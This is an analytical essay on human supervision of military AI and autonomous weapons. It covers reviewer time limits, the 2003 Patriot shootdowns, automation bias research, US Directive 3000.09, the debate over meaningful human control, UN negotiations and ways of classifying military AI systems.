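Suppose one supervisor watches eight armed drones by looking at each video feed for five seconds in turn, so each drone is out of view for 35 seconds in every 40. A drone that picks a wrong target reaches it 20 seconds after starting its dive, and the supervisor needs five seconds from first seeing the dive to recognise the mistake and stop it. If the dive can begin at any moment, the supervisor will be too late about half the time. With four drones, a supervisor with the same job title and stop button would always be in time, though sometimes only just.

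The US military expects more of its people to work this way. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions in current practice, and AI initiating them in future systems while people monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the passage about AI initiating actions concerns the future, but monitoring is harder than approving because the person has to notice a problem while there is still time to stop the action.

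### Twenty reviewers and 5,000 targets

Suppose a headquarters has 20 people who check proposed targets, ten on each of two 12-hour shifts. Together they work 240 hours a day, or 14,400 minutes.

| Proposed targets per day | Minutes for each |
|---|---|
| 100 | 144 |
| 340 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 14 |
| 5,000 | Under 3 |

The team is invented. The rates of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 are close to those Steckler gives for Maven at successive stages, and 340 is roughly the number of targets US forces struck per day in Iran.

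The real figures would be lower, because reviewers also eat, write notes and brief the next shift. If two people had to check each target independently, the 14 minutes available for each check would fall to seven. Targets also arrive unevenly. If half of a day's 1,000 arrived within two hours, the ten reviewers on duty would have 2.4 minutes for each.

Three minutes may be enough for a reviewer to confirm that a box on the screen contains a truck. To catch an outdated record, the reviewer would need to find out things like when anyone last checked what a building is used for, and three minutes is probably too short for that.

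Errors can therefore grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose 5 percent of proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong ones when they have 14 minutes for each proposal but only 40 percent when they have three. If proposals rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a day and review time falls from 14 minutes to three, the number of mistakes reviewers miss each day rises from 10 to 150, a 15-fold increase, even though the software is no less accurate.

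Reviewers could sort the proposals first. If they gave 4,600 of the 5,000 a one-minute look, they would have more than 24 minutes for each of the other 400. This helps if they can spot the doubtful cases in that minute, but a school that an old database lists as a barracks would look like a valid target.

A large number of proposed targets can therefore take away the review time that stored data seemed to allow. For fixed targets, a headquarters can restore the 14 minutes by capping the number of proposals or hiring 80 more reviewers, but no one can lengthen a drone's dive or a missile's flight to allow more review. Reviewers of fixed targets have three minutes each because someone chose or allowed that pace.

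### When review has to come before launch

If a drone can attack after losing its communications link, people have to finish all their checks before it loses the link. Adding reviewers cannot help after that.

Some weapons can already operate at least partly without human control. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Ukrainian operators in Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, chose the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the signal. The Russian V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator.

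Before launch, people can limit where the weapon operates, for how long, and what it may attack. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second for 30 minutes with no other limits. It could end up anywhere within 36 kilometres of the launch point, an area of about 4,070 square kilometres. If there is one farm vehicle per ten square kilometres that its software could mistake for a tank, the area contains about 400 of them. If a planner confines the drone to a two-by-three-kilometre box, the box will contain fewer than one such vehicle on average, and the planner can look at recent pictures of all of it.

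Limits on target type depend on what the sensors can tell apart. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that recognises a heavy armoured shape, a powerful engine and vibrations in the ground. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but perhaps not from a bulldozer. A commander could keep it away from building sites and use it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines but tanks may still be there.

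The planner may have hours for this, far longer than the target reviewers in the example, but cannot react to anything that happens afterwards. The longer the gap between approval and attack, the more the approval depends on a forecast. Just Security gives the case of a brigade that launches a swarm against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is uncertain whether the commander's approval still extends to a search for individual tanks in the area. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank or a civilian lorry can travel ten kilometres in 20 minutes.

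### The Patriot losses of 2003

The best-documented failures of human supervision over a fast weapon come from the invasion of Iraq. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies each one, and shows the results to a small crew in a control van. It can either wait for the crew to authorise each shot or fire by itself unless the crew stops it.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so it appeared to the battery's crew as a missile coming towards them.

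The crew had few ways to check this. Friendly aircraft normally carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which answers a coded radio query. The battery received no answer, and the British board of inquiry thought the Tornado's device had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters through a neighbouring unit's radio and lacked the wider picture of the air traffic around them.

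The board, whose findings the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, blamed several causes. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered weapons from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The board also criticised the rules for engaging such missiles and the routing of aircraft.

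The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board found that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. A little more time would therefore have helped even without new outside information. But a crew that waits while a real missile approaches may die, so calling the decision careless would be unfair.

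Within two days, the danger was clear to pilots too. When a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, the pilot fired a missile at the radar, but nobody was hurt.

On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the Patriot operators had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the display showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. Officers ordered the launchers made ready to prepare for a shot, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

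In the Tornado case, a person in the loop approved the shot based on one wrong classification. According to Scharre, the second crew was only on the loop but believed that a person still had to give the order to fire. They could have stopped the launch only if they had known it was about to happen.

The Defense Science Board published a study of Patriot's performance in 2005, eleven years before it divided autonomy into at rest and in motion. Patriot had done well against real ballistic missiles. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, one fatal misclassification in a million would be enough to cause two losses. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so this was the same problem as in the gearbox example, with far worse consequences.

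The Board recommended better identification equipment, a better shared picture of the airspace, and more human control over Patriot's largely automatic operation. Patriot's crews sat beside stationary launchers with a working display, but being nearby gave them no independent evidence about the target.

### Automation bias

The Patriot crews may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is hard to tell from an accident whether they did, because a crew with a minute to act and no other information might reasonably accept the output. Experiments can separate automation bias from reasonable acceptance by letting people form their own opinion before they see the machine's output.

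In an experiment published in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in an image belonged to their own side or to an adversary. Some participants then received an identification from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent the analyst or AI was said to be and measured who changed their answer.

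People's reliance on AI advice varied with how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly reluctant to accept the advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, a person's general trust in AI and the description of the helper's competence also affected the results.

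The sample is large and represents the general public, which makes it useful for studying people in general but less useful for studying Patriot crews. The participants were not trained operators. They identified aircraft in a survey, where their mistakes could not kill anyone, and they did not have to stay alert through a night shift.

The new experiment provides little evidence of how often trained crews make this mistake. Trained operators know more about their equipment, so they might resemble the better-informed participants, but general knowledge of AI is different from knowing when a particular radar tends to be wrong. It would still be rash to assume that trained crews are immune. The Tornado inquiry found that training had encouraged trust, and an older review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found automation bias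 in both novices and experts and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it.

Accepting the machine's answer can be sensible. Suppose an operator working alone identifies 80 percent of aircraft correctly and the machine identifies 95 percent. An operator who always agrees with the machine will be right 95 percent of the time. But the organisation then loses the human check it employs the operator to provide. The check is useful only if the operator has other evidence, such as an IFF reply or a call to another unit, and time to use it.

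In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former US Army Ranger platoon leader Ray Ramos describes how agreement among sources can mislead even when no AI is involved. During a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. The intercepts had probably made everyone expect an enemy, so the three reports were not independent.

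### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on how much control people must have over autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version on November 21, 2012, and the department updated it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office at the time, presented the update to reporters. He said it did not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported.

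The directive binds the US military and sorts its weapons by who selects the target.

| Category | What the weapon does | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator selected | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets, while an operator can stop it | On the loop |
| Autonomous | Selects and engages targets without further intervention once activated | Out of the loop |

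According to Just Security, the category depends on policy as well as engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission with an operator only supervising, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator made the final decision to attack. A change in the rules, or perhaps in the drone's settings, could move it to a different category.

Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. The Department of War says these reviews are in addition to the testing and approval that every weapon undergoes. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or mass attacks, if they target objects, not people. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify for this exemption, although Patriot's record shows that defensive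 weapons can also kill the wrong people.

The directive does not cover some other systems, including mines, unguided munitions and cyber capabilities. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that several other policies already govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a requirement in the directive. That may be reasonable, but the Defense Science Board's automated cyber-response could act in less than a second, which leaves people less time to review or stop it than they have with most of the weapons the directive covers.

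The directive's rules apply to weapons. Software that recommends targets is not itself a weapon, so Maven also seems to fall outside those rules, and the 20 reviewers in the earlier example would work under other ones. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan operations and propose actions would fit.

The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and its surroundings. That is a fair reason, but the vagueness also makes a violation hard to prove.

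Wood quotes three of the directive's more concrete requirements. The system must be easy for trained operators to understand, give clear feedback on its status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements cover what an operator can see and do, but none sets a minimum time to review or stop an action. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the period and area that its commander intended, or else to stop or ask for further instructions.

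It is hard to judge how strict the senior review is in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The military may have proposed no weapon of the relevant kind, or every proposal may have qualified for an exemption.

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the description above is of the 2023 version.

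The order came during a dispute over whether AI suppliers could limit how the Pentagon uses their models. In January, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon retaliated, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A Senate panel has since approved rules of its own. Another senator, Ruben Gallego, asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from killing US troops by mistake, according to his office. Given what happened in 2003, any answer should cover what a crew will be able to check and how long it will have.

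### The dispute over meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons want a stronger standard than appropriate judgement. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and wanted it to apply to individual attacks. Human Rights Watch agrees that controlling an operation as a whole is not enough. The phrase has since lost favour in the UN talks, but the idea behind it has survived. Countries in those talks agreed in November 2026 to draw up rules by 2028, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*.

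The case for human review rests partly on the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to spare those who are wounded or surrendering. These judgements often depend on what is happening at that moment. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer which from behaviour and context. Ramos argues that software only compares patterns and cannot make that judgement, however much data it has.

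Critics also worry about responsibility. In Wood's summary, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give two conditions for meaningful control. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons, and someone who properly understands what it does must be answerable for the result. They conclude that autonomous weapons are likely to fail the first condition.

Wood accepts that people must control weapons, but denies that they must do so at the moment of attack. He compares a weapon to a thermostat, which keeps an office at the temperature its owner chose even when a sick visitor needs the room warmer. If the visitor suffers, the owner has been thoughtless but was still in control. No weapon understands moral reasons, but the law places the duty to do so on the people who use weapons, not on the weapons themselves.

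He also thinks that requiring control over each attack would ban too much. Systems that shoot down incoming missiles often have to fire before a person could react, and few people object to them. Taken literally, the requirement could also rule out long-range artillery and weapons that scatter several warheads, since nobody can foresee the exact conditions where each one lands.

On this view, the rules people set beforehand are what matter. People choose the place, time, target type and sensors, and keep the weapon away from situations it cannot handle. A weapon used within these limits extends its user's will. Wood assumes that users act in good faith and know the weapon's weaknesses. He excludes weapons that learn during use, because people could no longer tell in advance what their rules would limit.

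The argument does show that a weapon can be under control when nobody is watching it. An anti-tank weapon over an empty desert, with a ten-minute limit, may be under tighter control than a target list whose reviewers have three minutes per name. But Wood's standard for control is low. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is using it criminally. If so, knowing that a weapon is under meaningful human control doesn't help us much in judging whether it is safe to use, and nearly all the protection for civilians has to come from the limits on its use.

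Limits also cannot cover everything that may change after launch. A tank crew might climb out and surrender while the drone is on its way. The drone would still recognise a tank, and the commander would not know to call off the attack. Wood could reply that the same is true of an artillery shell, but a shell lands within a minute or two, while a drone may search for an hour. His comparison with anti-tank mines has a similar weakness. Most countries have banned mines that people set off by stepping on them, largely because nobody decides who the victim will be.

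Ramos and Wood disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ramos wants a person to make every lethal decision in close ground combat, but allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in well-ordered airspace. Wood's conditions would be easiest to meet in the same places, and very hard to meet in a city street, where a planner cannot know who will be there in half an hour. The Tornado and the F/A-18 were lost in airspace that the coalition controlled, so even there someone has to establish, before handing over the decision, that the weapon can tell its targets from everything else that may fly past.

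## Other ways to divide military AI

Directive 3000.09 separates weapons from advice, so it covers a drone that picks its own targets but not software that recommends targets to an officer. The Defense Science Board instead separates machines from software. Armed forces and researchers also sort military AI by its purpose, the functions it performs and the harm it could do, and the same system can look routine under one of these divisions and dangerous under another.

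### By purpose: the 2026 US strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials and commanders to turn the US military into an "AI-first" force. The strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026) lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in three mission areas.

| Mission area | Project | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
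| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents support commanders, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Developers improve simulations, to stay ahead of enemies who use AI |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Deterrence relies on changing pressure instead of fixed positions |
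| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Three million civilian and military staff get commercial AI models |
| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | The department works out how to build agents quickly and securely for its internal work |

The department uses the list to manage the projects. Each project has a single leader, reports monthly to the deputy secretary and had six months to give its users a first demonstration. For managing projects, it makes little difference whether the software runs on a server or a drone. GenAI.mil, which is for the whole workforce, and Agent Network, which is for fighting, could use the same language model.

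The memorandum does not set different levels of testing for the three areas. Its statements that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" apply to the whole department. It lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, alongside contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in a statute, so the field tests that US law requires for weapons should remain, but the board may waive many of the department's own procedures.

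The memorandum also sets a goal of putting the latest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. If testers wanted 3,000 independent runs of a planning agent and an expert needed 15 minutes to grade each one, the grading would take 750 hours, or nearly four weeks for five people working full time. That much testing would be excessive for a model that drafts memos but may be too little for one that helps to plan attacks, yet the strategy sets the same 30-day goal for both.

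### By function: SIPRI's categories

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sort the tasks that a machine performs by itself instead of sorting the machines. Their study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) uses five broad categories:

- **Mobility:** the machine steers, avoids obstacles or returns to base.
- **Health management:** it detects its own faults or recharges itself.
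- **Interoperability:** it works with other machines or with people, as in a swarm.
- **Battlefield intelligence:** it collects or analyses information, for example to locate gunfire.
- **Use of force:** it finds, tracks, ranks or attacks targets.

Researchers and diplomats can use the categories to establish what existing weapons do without a person. Two drones may both fly themselves home and report their own faults, while only one chooses what to attack. Calling both "autonomous" hides the difference that matters most in the debate about weapons. Scharre similarly advises naming the task before calling a machine autonomous.

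Functions also help testers choose a method, such as stored images for a detector and a simulator or a range for steering.

The scheme gives little indication of how serious a failure would be. Its health management category, for example, covers both a flat-battery warning in a small robot and a warning about a failing helicopter gearbox. SIPRI designed the categories for weapons and military vehicles, so software that works only on a computer network does not fit them well.

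### By relation to force

Lawyers and diplomats care most about who decides to attack. A decision-support system informs a person's choice of target, while an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets itself. *Target Selection by Machines*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, treats the ability to select targets as the defining feature of an autonomous weapon system. This definition excludes a weapon that only strikes a target a person has already chosen.

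The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses the category of autonomous weapons to propose new law. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly. It also recommended that other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as warships. Under this limit, they could not target a bridge just because soldiers happen to be using it.

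Governments have been negotiating a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems in a Group of Governmental Experts, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The chair's June 2026 draft describes such a system as one or more weapons combined with technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening.

The GGE on LAWS spent two years arguing over whether to include "identify". It dropped the word at one stage, but restored it in its December *Rolling text* (2025) and kept it in the June draft. The ICRC also took part in the drafting, and Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that delegations discussed the ICRC's wording on the critical functions of these weapons in September 2025.

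The extra word could let some weapons escape the definition. Suppose an operator marks ten trucks on a map as enemy vehicles, and a drone later decides which of them to attack. The drone selects and engages the target, but a government could argue that a person identified the target. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon only has to select and engage targets to count as autonomous, so this drone would probably qualify in the United States.

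The UN draft's use of "and" also matters. A bill in the U.S. Congress instead covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. The pilot of a Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance finds and selects the target, and the software then makes the final approach. The UN draft excludes this drone because the software performs only the last function, but the main clause of the bill, read literally, would include it.

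### Selection before the final decision

A person can approve every attack and still leave much of the target selection to software, so the boundary between advice and weapons is less clear in practice than in principle. Suppose a program examines 10,000 vehicles and shows an officer 50 possible targets, of which the officer approves 40. The officer has made 50 decisions, but the program had already ruled out 9,950 vehicles and chosen which facts to show about the rest. If it leaves out a report that one truck belongs to a hospital, the officer may approve the truck as a target even after checking in good faith.

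E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* (2022) argues that software can influence a military decision long before the commander takes it, just as a cook who uses chilli powder instead of nutmeg changes the dinner before anyone eats. The commander's approval still matters, because a commander who notices a missing report can say no. But calling the software "support" gives little indication of how much it has decided.

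Support software is also close to combat. US Central Command used Claude through Maven in the campaign against Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). An enemy could try to mislead such software without touching a weapon. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that a support system becomes both more useful and more exposed as it holds more data. A forged shipping document could be enough to mislead both the system and the analyst who trusts it.

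The UN has paid less attention to this software than to weapons. UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (2023) notes that UN members had until then discussed military AI mainly in the expert group on autonomous weapons. They have since widened the debate, and in June 2026 they met in Geneva for informal exchanges on military AI as a whole.

### Where the UN talks stand at the end of 2026

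The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains elements of a possible agreement, which the group had worked on for three years. A month earlier, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's draft.

Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, asked the convention's review conference in November to start those negotiations. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. It did not promise binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. About 100 countries had supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding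 Agreement*.

The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can stop an agreement. This gave the minority who were opposed a strong position. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down". The states now have an agreed text to work from, which they lacked three years ago, but none has accepted a new legal duty.

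Even a binding treaty that used the June definition would probably not cover Maven, because a person selects the target and orders the strike. The treaty could restrict a drone that autonomously attacks one vehicle without restricting software that helps plan thousands of strikes.

### By consequence

One way to divide military AI is by the harm a mistake could cause and how likely that harm is. Britain's JSP 936 is an official example, with five risk levels and matching approval rules. It rates each use separately, so the same chatbot could get a low rating for summarising complaints about canteen food and a high one for reporting on a foreign ship's cargo.

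This is the only one of the five divisions that directly addresses how much scrutiny a system needs, but the harm is difficult to rate. Suppose one system kills one person in every 10,000 uses, while another has a single failure in every two million uses that kills 200 people. Both cause an average of one death per 10,000 uses, but many officials would want more checks on the second because so many people would die at once.

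The second system is also much harder to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below one in two million, testers would need about six million independent trials without a failure, compared with 30,000 for the first. Anyone scrutinizing the rarest disasters therefore has to rely on engineering arguments and limits on use as well as trials.

Officials also have to decide how much risk to accept. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) summarises a May 2026 UN webinar at which some panellists raised the engineering rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, designers keep reducing a risk until further reductions would take far more resources than they are worth. The panel noted that nobody has yet set out acceptable risk thresholds for military AI.

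Existing safety standards can fill part of the gap. One suggestion at the webinar was to treat an AI system as unsuitable for a task if it cannot meet the threshold that an older system had to meet, rather than lower the threshold. That is a sensible default, but it needs an exception where the older system is worse. A ship's crew may be safer with an unreliable missile warning than with none.

### Five systems under five divisions

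The table places five systems from earlier sections under each division. The placements are judgements, since none of the schemes classifies all five.

| System | Board's category | Purpose | Main function | Relation to force | Worst likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | At rest | Enterprise | Health management | Neither: it advises mechanics | A missed fault causes a fatal crash |
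| Maven | At rest | Warfighting or intelligence | Battlefield intelligence and parts of targeting | Decision support | Strikes kill many civilians |
| X-62A | In motion | Warfighting | Mobility | Neither, as flown in the tests | A collision kills the crews |
| Mine-hunting undersea vehicle | In motion | Warfighting | Mobility and battlefield intelligence | Unclear if it can also destroy mines | A missed mine sinks a ship |
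| AI agent on a live network | At rest | Enterprise or warfighting | No close match | Usually neither | A base loses its network during an attack |

The signals conflict sharply for Maven. The labels "at rest" and "decision support" suggest light scrutiny, but its possible consequences are among the worst in the table. Its apparent purpose also depends on how it is described. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, describes it as a platform that analyses and combines sensor data "for real-time object detection", which sounds like intelligence work, but commanders use it to run attacks.

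For the undersea vehicle, the conflict is over which part to examine. If the vehicle finds a mine and destroys it with an explosive charge without human approval, it arguably identifies, selects and engages a target, so a lawyer would want to know when it can set off the charge. But the vehicle is more likely to get people killed by missing a mine. If it finds 95 percent of the 40 mines in a channel, two remain, and a ship may enter because the vehicle reported the channel clear. Reviewers who treated it only as a possible autonomous weapon might focus on the charge and pay too little attention to the sonar.

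Predictive maintenance is labeled as at rest, on the enterprise side of the department and unrelated to force, but these reassuring labels would not justify skipping the scheduled inspection of a helicopter gearbox. New permissions could make the network agent riskier while changing only its entry in the last column.

When the labels disagree, the possible harm is the best guide to how much checking to do. The other divisions help decide what to check. For systems that involve motion or mobility, that means closed-loop tests, and for decision support it means the records behind a recommendation and how much time people have to read them.

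### The dispute over shared vocabulary

In *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, Warner and Romansky (2026) call for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries. According to the Australian Air Force's summary of their October article, the lack of shared definitions and reliable data hinders governance more than advanced weapons do. The summary presents common terms, international cooperation and databases such as AIMID as ways to help Warner and Romansky's cause.

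Mislabeling a military system can be dangerous. The National Defense University's *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* describes a system called "autonomous" that depends on a remote operator. A commander may send it into an area with heavy jamming and lose control of it. Calling a machine "remotely operated" when it can select targets by itself may lead the commander to underestimate what it could attack.

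The term "accuracy" causes similar trouble. Richard reports that for AI developers it means the share of correct answers on a particular test set. A diplomat or commander may take it to mean that the system will behave predictably in battle. Panellists at the webinar feared that a loose reading of the term would encourage too much trust in the system and leave people less time for decisions, including those about targets.

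Vendors have a reason to keep terms like "autonomous" vague. Two technology executives complain in War on the Rocks that vendors apply the word to anything from advanced autopilots to fully independent machines. The executives admit their own commercial interest, but according to Just Security, contractors are also likely to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. A buyer could ask which tasks the machine performs without a person and what it does when its communications link fails.

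However, there is a good case against making everyone use the same categories. Richard's panellists observed that engineers define terms narrowly so that they can measure them, while lawyers and diplomats may deliberately leave room for interpretation. An engineer can test whether a boat detector finds 95 percent of boats, but not whether an officer used "appropriate" judgement. A single definition could leave engineers with something they can't measure, or lawyers with a number that doesn't address the legal question.

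The choice of definition also affects what people build. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of "trustworthy". Money will probably go to security and testing if technical officials define the word, and to better displays and tools that soldiers are willing to use if operators define it. A force needs both, and a single official definition could favour one group's needs over the other's.

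More specific categories may help more than broad ones. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues that criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. For example, the weakness of a drone's terminal guidance in smoke is no argument against a gearbox model, which has a different weakness, poor repair records.

Warner and Romansky's argument is stronger for misunderstandings between people who have to work together than for governance as a whole. Shared definitions would not have produced a treaty in November, because the leading developers of these weapons want fewer restrictions and could fully understand a ban and still oppose it. Richard notes that negotiators can agree on a text and still disagree about what it requires.

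Translating between vocabularies may be more realistic than agreeing on a single one. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial US–Chinese talks on AI and national security since 2019. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the two sides wrote parallel glossaries so that each could see exactly what the other meant without giving up its own definitions.

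Armed forces could do something similar when they hand over equipment. The crew of a mine-hunting vehicle would learn very little from the label "autonomous". They would learn more from a plain note that the vehicle keeps searching if it loses contact but will not set off a charge without an order.
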